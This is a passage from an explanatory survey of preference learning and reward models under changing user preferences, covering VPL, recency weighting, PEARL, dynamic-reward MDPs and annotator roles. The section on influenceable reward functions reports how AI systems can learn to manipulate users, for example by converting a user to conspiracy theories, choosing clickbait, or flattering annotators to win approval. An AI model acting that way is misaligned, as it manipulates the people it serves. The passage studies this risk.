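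If all eight labels came from one hurried session, about seven of them would favour the short answer. The model's odds that the user prefers short answers would then be e¹², or more than 160,000 to 1. The next time the user was at leisure, the model would predict the wrong choice 88% of the time. Its average loss would be 1.89 per label, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every choice a probability of 50%.

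VPL's z is continuous, so it could also take a value between those for the two kinds of user. A score gap of 0.51 would exactly match the five "long" labels out of eight. The model would then predict a 62.5% chance that the user prefers the long answer, which is too low when the user has time and far too high when they are in a hurry.

### Why the order of the labels matters

The attention layer in VPL's encoder treats a person's comparisons as an unordered set, so shuffling them doesn't change z. Five "long" labels followed by three "short" ones give the same z as the reverse order. But a user who has just chosen three short answers may be in a hurry, or may have changed their mind for good. The encoder can't represent either possibility, because it has no information about which labels came last. The simplified transformer that Sun and colleagues analysed has the same limitation, since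 it averages over the example comparisons.

Adding dates to the labels would not be enough. The simulated users in VPL's experiments never change, so training an encoder on them would not teach it to use the dates.

If the model instead allows a 10% chance that the user's state switches between one comparison and the next, it is a hidden Markov model. After five "long" labels and then three "short" ones, it assigns a 97% probability that the user wanted a short answer in the last comparison. If the three "short" labels come first, it assigns a 98% probability that the user wanted a long one.

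If the chance of switching is zero, this model becomes the one with a fixed z. If it is 50%, each state is an independent coin toss, as in DPL, so past choices no longer help predict the next one. A realistic rate lies in between and depends on the time between comparisons, because a person is more likely to stay in a hurry for another minute than for another week.

### A separate z for each session

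A developer could keep VPL's design but give each session its own z, as if each session came from a different person. This assumes that z stays constant within a session and starts afresh in the next one.

Suppose the user in the example is hurried in half of their sessions. A fixed z would predict their choices correctly half the time. With a new z for each session, the model would be right 79% of the time after one label from that session and 85% after three, close to the maximum of 88%. But the user would have to make some comparisons in every session, and the model would lose information about their lasting tastes as well as their moods between sessions.

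Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, tried to keep both. Their system stores notes about a user's preferences, such as "include type hints" for coding questions, and uses a vector to decide which notes to show the chatbot:

user vector = β_L × long-term vector + β_S × short-term vector,

where β_L and β_S are fixed weights. Both vectors change after each message from the user, according to whether it contains words such as "thanks" or "redo". The long-term vector carries over between sessions. The short-term vector fades from turn to turn and returns to zero when a new session starts. This is a trait plus a state, on the assumption that a state never outlasts the session. A need that lasts six weeks would end up in the long-term vector, which would have to unlearn it later.

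In a test with 60 simulated users, the system solved 55.2% of maths and coding problems, compared with 52.0% for the same system without the vectors. The share of sessions that ran out of turns fell from 44.3% to 26.4%. In a smaller test, the success rate was 74.0% with both vectors, 72.7% with only the short-term one, 71.3% with only the long-term one and 70.0% with neither. Each version ran for 150 sessions, so adjacent results differ by only two sessions, which could easily be chance. The simulated users' preferences also persisted across sessions, so the test couldn't show whether the short-term vector would detect a mood.

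### Giving recent labels more weight

If preferences drift in one direction, old labels become misleading. An early remedy for language models was non-stationary DPO, which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, designed for datasets collected over a long period. It multiplies the loss for each label by

γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the present, t is the time step when the annotator made the choice, and γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.95, a label from 21 steps ago counts about 36% as much as one from the last step.

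Son and colleagues let preferences change in any way, gradually or in jumps, as long as the total change stays below a known limit. However, they use one reward function for everyone at each time step, so the method represents a population whose views shift together. The guarantee is also weaker than for fixed preferences. The bound on the policy's loss shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels rather than the square root, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many labels rather than 4 times as many.

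The experiments used simulated drift. In one, a reward model labelled pairs of answers up to step 51, 66 or 81 of 100, and a different reward model labelled the rest. Non-stationary DPO beat ordinary DPO by up to 20 percentage points when the change came late and reversed most of the labels, and it matched ordinary DPO when nothing changed. In another, survey answers moved gradually from American opinion to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion. Non-stationary DPO scored above 60% and the standard methods about 55%. Adding the time step to the prompt barely helped.

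Recency weighting works better for this kind of drift than for moods. Suppose the three "short" labels in the example come last. If each label counts half as much as the next one, the model assigns a 95% probability to the user preferring short answers. If each counts nine tenths as much, it assigns a 63% probability to the user preferring long ones. Neither weighting helps if the user's mood tomorrow is unrelated to their mood today. Halving is worse in that case, because the estimate of the user's current taste then mostly reflects their latest mood.

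### Forgetting only what has changed

Someone who switches from short answers to long ones probably still wants them to be accurate. Recency weighting discounts old evidence about accuracy and length at the same rate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) instead assumes that preferences change in some respects and stay the same in others.

PEARL chooses which of several language models' replies to show a user, and sees a rating only for that reply. It tracks its uncertainty along each direction in its feature space, where a direction might correspond to verbosity or formality. Ratings normally reduce this uncertainty. But if a prediction is off by more than PEARL's recent average error for that user, PEARL raises the uncertainty again along the direction of that reply's features. If the user's taste in verbosity has flipped, PEARL can then relearn it without relearning formality.

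The recent average error is 0.3 times the old average plus 0.7 times the latest error. If a user's errors have averaged 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the next one is 0.6, the average rises to 0.435. PEARL therefore responds to a change after a single rating, but an unusually harsh rating from a tired user would have the same effect. According to Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, PEARL raises the uncertainty in about 40% of interactions, far more often than people's lasting tastes are likely to change.

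On PRISM data with moderate simulated drift, PEARL scored 4.0 points higher than a system that kept learning but always showed the reply with the highest predicted rating. It beat methods that forget everything at the same rate by 3 to 10 points. When preferences were stable, it did about as well as always choosing the reply with the highest predicted rating.

A model that stopped learning before the drift scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 for choosing replies at random. Suppose a fraction f of users reverse their preferences, and their old best replies are now worse than their new best ones by an average of Δ. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also proved that such a model then loses at least fΔ per interaction for as long as it runs. If half the users change and Δ is 0.4, the loss is at least 0.2 per interaction on the rating scale. VPL is exposed to the same problem if the developer infers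 z once and never updates it.

### Inferring a change from recent context

A reward model that learns from examples in its prompt can adapt without retraining if the developer keeps replacing old comparisons with new ones. This approach assumes that z has stayed constant over the comparisons in the prompt. Using only a few recent comparisons makes that assumption more likely to hold but gives the model less evidence. In the snack-gamble experiment by Sun and colleagues, cutting the examples from sixteen to four lowered accuracy for new people by five percentage points when the model had no response times.

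Such a model treats a person whose preferences have changed as a new person, so it may perform poorly if the new preferences are unlike any in its training data. In a test on simulated people, GPT-2 correctly predicted 92.5% of choices when the people's preferences resembled those in training, and 69.4% when they did not. Adding response time data raised the lower figure to 87.5%.

Events that people mention could also reveal a change in their preferences before they make any new comparisons. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) measured how often preferences change after such events. Over 13 weeks, 160 people repeatedly named an experience they had planned. They rated six preferences it might affect on a seven-point scale, before the event and two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. This percentage isn't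 adjusted for changes that would occur without an event, so it probably includes some ordinary inconsistency in people's ratings.

Li and colleagues then built a test in which preferences stay constant until a life event changes several at once. In one example, a simulated user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and now wants direct advice, but never says so. After six months of conversations, a language model has to pick the most suitable of five replies, and one of the wrong replies suits the old preference.

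Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the 25 models in the main test, scored 52.8%. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Of their wrong answers, 29.2% matched the old preference, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. These differences are small compared with how hard the questions were overall. Li and colleagues had selected questions that five models got wrong without the conversation history.

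A follow-up on 200 changed preferences gives clearer evidence that models struggle to infer changes. Gemini 4 Argon, a newer model, scored 63.5% with the full history and 58.0% with only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence that stated the change to those conversations raised the score by 11 points. Human annotators could usually infer the change. Given the old preference and the user's messages about the event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference in 87% of 60 cases. Searching the history for passages similar to the question made models less accurate, because a user discussing a new job may not mention how they like to receive advice.

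### When the system's answers change the person

All these methods assume that z changes independently of the system. But an assistant that talks to someone every day may change what that person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a framework for this case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

They started from the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual model of step-by-step decisions. A system in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). A dynamic-reward MDP adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. It plays the same role as z. The reward function becomes R_θ, and the probability of the next step becomes

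T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Because θ′ depends on a, the system's action can change the person as well as the world.

In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so showing him one gets a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one gets +100. The total is +100 after three steps and +800 after ten, both better than doing nothing. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each made with his preferences at the time, will therefore convert him. The original Bob would want never to see such material, even if he came to like it, but the converted Bob would always want to see it, so no policy is best by both standards.

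The mathematics doesn't determine which Bob is right. The same numbers could describe someone who hates running until they have done it for a month, and many people would welcome being influenced in that way.

Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy for it changes how θ develops, compared with a system that does nothing. For a simple class of cases with one irreversible change, they proved that maximizing the sum of current ratings creates this incentive if the system plans far enough ahead and the person's long-run average reward can be higher after the change than any policy could make it without the change.

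The problem remains even when a system plans only one step ahead. Such a system will choose clickbait, which gets a high immediate reward but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system that plans further ahead may avoid it.

They then compared eight answers to the question of which preferences should count.

| Notion of alignment | Preferences used to judge each action | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
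| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores objections the person had earlier |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still influence them |
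| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the system may not alter how they develop | May allow little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has declared correct | Someone has to choose the set, and the system can still influence people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each of which must find the system no worse than inaction | Often allows only inaction |

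None of the eight notions avoids both undesirable influence and impractical caution in every example. The examples are tiny and invented, so they show that each notion can fail but not how often. But Carroll and colleagues assumed that the designer knows every possible reward function and how actions change θ. Real developers know neither, so their task is harder.

Several existing methods resemble rows of this table. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to final reward because annotators judge an answer after it has affected them, so an answer that flatters or misleads them into approving of it will score well. Son and colleagues place non-stationary DPO closest to privileged and initial reward. This method treats preferences at the end of data collection as the ones that matter, and the finished model stays fitted to them.

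VPL with a fixed z is closest to the initial reward objective, which judges everything by the user's initial preferences. If a developer infers z from a user of a therapy chatbot who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and trains the chatbot to maximize r(a, z) over long conversations, the chatbot will learn to encourage those patterns, even if the user would have come to question them. Using the initial preferences also doesn't prevent the system from influencing the user. In another of the examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimizes for his original preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

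A reward model with a fixed z can't represent this influence, because r(a, z) has no term for the effect of a on z. If a chatbot gives only short answers for several months, a user who preferred long answers by 2 points might come to prefer short ones by 2. If the developer then infers z again from new comparisons, the model will predict that the user chooses the short answer 88% of the time, up from 12%, and the chatbot will appear to suit this user very well. Recency weighting and PEARL would also follow the change, but they wouldn't represent the chatbot as its cause. To represent the cause, a model would need to estimate how z′ depends on both z and a, as the transition function in a dynamic-reward MDP does.

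## Which context should a reward model keep, and which should it average away?

A woman who has just lost her job asks a chatbot what to do. Tonight she prefers an answer that only comforts her to one that gives advice, but tomorrow she will prefer the advice. A developer could treat her distress as a reason to comfort her tonight or as a distortion that hides what she really wants.

Suppose she is calm on 60% of occasions, when advice scores 1 point higher for her, and distressed on the other 40%, when comfort scores 1 point higher. Now take a paid annotator who compares the same two answers on other people's behalf. He is rested for 60% of his labels and favours advice by 1 point. For the other 40% he is exhausted and favours the comforting answer by 1 point because it is shorter. Their labels follow the same pattern, so a latent-variable model fits both people equally well with the same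 two values of z and the same scores. The developer can then use those scores in three ways:

| Use of z | Advice's lead when calm or rested | Advice's lead when distressed or exhausted |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the current state | +1 | −1 |
| Average over both states | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Always use the calm or rested state | +1 | +1 |

It makes sense for the reward model to use the woman's current state, because she will read the answer in that state. For the annotator, it makes more sense to use his rested state, because the eventual reader doesn't share his exhaustion. Averaging wouldn't remove the effect of his exhaustion, since no opposite state balances it.

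The labels give no reason to choose one row of the table over another. Knowing that z stands for exhaustion wouldn't be enough to decide either, because an exhausted user may have a good reason to want a short answer. The developer also has to decide whose needs the answer should serve.

### Making the context visible

One option is to state the context instead of leaving it hidden. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the prediction of a preference into two steps. The model picks a context, such as "the user wants comfort", and then predicts which answer is better in that context. If c is the true context and ĉ the one the model picks, then

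error ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|,

where Δ is the true score gap between the answers and Δ̂ is the model's estimate. The part before the plus sign is the error the model would make if it knew the context. The rest is the cost of picking the wrong one.

Suppose the woman wants comfort, which puts the comforting answer 2 points ahead. Given that context, the model would estimate a lead of 1.5 points, but it infers that she wants a plan and puts the comforting answer 1 point behind. The bound is 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, which here equals the actual error. Since 2.5 of the 3 points come from the wrong inference about what she wants, asking her would help more than collecting better labels.

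To test context-specific prediction, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write over 20,000 examples, each with a question, two answers and two contexts, each favoring a different answer. A small reward model scored 51.0% without the context, 86.7% with a one-sentence context and 98.5% after training on such examples. GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1% with the context.

However, models sometimes failed to follow the context. When instructed in the context to give bad answers higher ratings, the small model still matched users' original choices on 64.8% of Chatbot Arena pairs. The specially trained version matched them on 51.8%, but a model that followed the instruction would have scored well below 50%. All these models are now obsolete, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

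The same team had GPT-4 Turbo write profiles of five simulated users from their past choices. The trained model's accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, and 76.2% with one based on 32. With the true profile, it was 80.3%. As in VPL, each user had one fixed context.

An inferred context can also make a mistaken choice look reasonable. On Chatbot Arena, contexts that GPT-4 wrote from the question and the two answers raised the trained model's accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 was also given the user's choice, accuracy rose to 90.9%. A model given the user's choice can usually produce a context that justifies it, even if the user clicked on the wrong answer.

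### When the user's objective also shapes the question

Context is harder to separate from content when users write their own questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe this with a causal graph, where each arrow means "influences":

C → X → Y, Y′
C, X, Y → R
C, X, Y′ → R′
R, R′ → L

C is the user's objective or other personal context, X the question, Y and Y′ the two answers, R and R′ the rewards the user privately assigns to them, and L the recorded choice. C is a confounder because it influences both the question and the choice. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialized questions and prefer more technical answers.

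If most people who ask about losing a job are distressed, a reward model may learn that the topic calls for comfort. A law student who asks about dismissal would then get sympathy. Assigning questions to people at random stops their objectives (C) from influencing which questions they judge (X). Their objectives still affect their choices.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with the version of HH-RLHF that has both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They varied ρ, the share of training examples where the objective matched the type of question, such as helpfulness for an ordinary request. At ρ = 0.5 the two were unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always matched. Each model learned from 30,000 examples and received the objective as an input. They compared three architectures:

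- *Base* feeds the objective and the text's embedding into a single network.
- *Multihead* builds one shared representation of the text and has a separate output for each objective.
- *Adversarial* adds a network that tries to guess the objective from the shared representation, and trains the representation to make this difficult.

| ρ | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
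|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

The adversarial model scored highest on mismatched test examples when the training data also contained some. When it contained none (ρ = 1), the adversarial model scored lowest, and no model reached 55%. Making a tenth of the training examples mismatched raised the adversarial model's score from 53.5% to 58.9%, so collecting even a few unusual combinations of question and objective can help more than a better architecture.

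Real developers have a harder task, because nobody tells them each user's objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices. The woman might explain that she wanted comfort because she was upset, but the developer would still have to decide whether to use that information.

### Tonight's choice or tomorrow's

Keswani and colleagues, who ran the kidney study, ask whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier preference, the later one or neither. They think the answer depends on why the preference changed. A system should follow changes that come from reflection or new values, and ignore those from fatigue or lapses of attention.

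The same change can fit either interpretation. If the kidney-study participants who came to rely on fewer features were tired, their earlier choices are a better guide, because they were still weighing everything, but if they had worked out what mattered to them, their later choices are better. Other participants kept weighing many features and kept changing their answers. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may not have settled views yet, in which case the developer should ask more questions and wait. Or they may prefer to consider each case afresh, and the system could then follow their current views and point out the inconsistencies. Even repeated choices from the same person couldn't show which explanation was right.

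For the woman who lost her job, the answer also depends on what she is judging tomorrow. If she wants advice only in tomorrow's conversation, her two preferences don't conflict, and the chatbot can comfort her tonight and advise her in the morning. They conflict only if she looks back and wishes tonight's answer had contained advice. The chatbot would then have to either override what she wants now or give her an answer she will regret. "Neither" might mean comforting her and mentioning only what can't wait, such as a deadline for appealing.

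### Extension, evidence or authority

When annotators choose on other people's behalf, how much their choices should count depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule them freely. Under evidence, annotators provide information about a fact or about the community's views. Under authority, annotators represent the public as a small legislature would, so their decision gives the developer a reason to comply even if the developer disagrees.

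The last two columns below apply these roles to the exhausted annotator and the distressed woman.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement | The exhausted annotator's label | Comfort or advice tonight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | As noise | An error if the designers would disagree | The company decides |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Usually by taking the majority view | Weaker evidence | Whichever helps her more |
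| Evidence about the community's views | A representative sample | By keeping the proportions | A misleading response | Whatever the community thinks appropriate |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | By a fair procedure, perhaps majority vote | Valid, like a tired voter's ballot | The panel decides |

Developers often leave the annotators' role unclear. OpenAI wrote that it was aligning InstructGPT to its researchers' preferences, which fits the extension role, but some of its instructions told annotators only to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne suggests this vagueness may partly explain why annotators often disagree. If so, an annotator's idea of the job is another source of hidden context. One annotator might consider what the company would want and pick the advice, while another might imagine being the user and pick the comfort.

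Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing a role for each. In the woman's case, the date of an appeal deadline is a fact, and the company can decide how warm the chatbot's tone should be. Reasonable people disagree about whether to withhold advice from someone in distress, so either extension or authority could be appropriate by Coyne's criteria. Someone must then decide how much each quality counts. Coyne acknowledges this and proposes using the same three models to decide, but this doesn't resolve the disagreement, because people can also disagree about the weights.

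None of the three roles gives the woman herself a say, because authority in this sense belongs to a representative group. The chatbot could ask whether she wants comfort or ideas.

### Asking again after the outcome

A rater's later judgement deserves more weight if she has learned something since the first one. *RLHS* (2025) proposed an early way to use such information, in which a person or an AI model rates advice after seeing a simulated outcome, such as whether a recommended product met the buyer's needs. This reduces the chatbot's incentive to win approval by raising false expectations.

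In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked real users to rate the same chatbot conversations twice. Their browser extension, BITE, requests one rating after a conversation and another when the user opens an email on a similar topic. Eight people used it for two weeks and re-rated 71 of 182 conversations, on average 44 hours later. They lowered their trust rating in 32 cases and raised it in 8 (p = 0.045). This difference could well be due to chance, since the researchers tested five qualities and had only eight participants.

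The interviews give clearer examples of what people can learn by waiting. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then found out that the policy no longer applied. But another said the repeated questions had made them warier of the chatbot's habit of affirming them, so asking again may itself change people's judgement.

People may also revise their ratings for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), experts rescored the same proposals after about three months. 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point, and 25% fell by a point. These shares are all multiples of an eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

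Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that hindsight bias may affect the later rating, and they don't claim it is the correct one. If the woman missed an appeal deadline because tonight's answer left it out, her later rating reflects something she didn't know before. If she is just calmer, she may have forgotten how much the comfort helped. But if a developer never asks for a later rating, a chatbot could learn to comfort people in ways that do them no good. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a health assistant that learns to say what patients find comforting in the moment instead of what helps them over time.

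### The case against filtering out unstable answers

A developer who can't tell reasons from distortions might prefer to train only on people who give consistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest weighting each annotator's contribution to the training loss by a reliability score, which could include how often the person gives the same answer when asked again. They think an annotator who repeats about 50% of their answers on two-way choices probably has no real preference.

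The woman would fail this test. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, she picks the answer that suits her current state 73% of the time. But her state varies, so her choices on two different occasions agree only 50.4% of the time. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators always choose advice and the other 40 are like her. Comfort gets 18% of the labels. If the developer weights annotators by their repeat rates, comfort's share falls to 11%. If the developer drops the inconsistent annotators, it falls to zero, because they are the only ones who ever wanted comfort.

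Such a filter would also favour people who judge by simple rules. In the kidney study, participants who considered more of the patients' features were less consistent. The filter would keep someone who always chose the patient with more children, but might exclude someone who weighed the number of children against waiting time and life expectancy.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found a related danger in spam filters meant to remove careless annotators. Many filters identified these annotators about equally well, but some were much more likely to remove honest people with minority opinions. With most of the filters, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinions without identifying careless ones more accurately. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a critical review of annotation practices, calls cleaning the data afterwards a "secondary site of erasure" for people whom datasets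 already underrepresent. This evidence is indirect because these filters mostly look for people who disagree with others rather than people who contradict themselves.

Keeping every label also has a drawback, because random answers pull every comparison towards an even split. But Ghafouri and colleagues want to exclude or give less weight only to answers that reflect no preference, and they note that real but unsettled views may become firmer with deliberation. A developer who deletes these unsettled answers, instead of asking the same people again later, won't learn what they would have decided.
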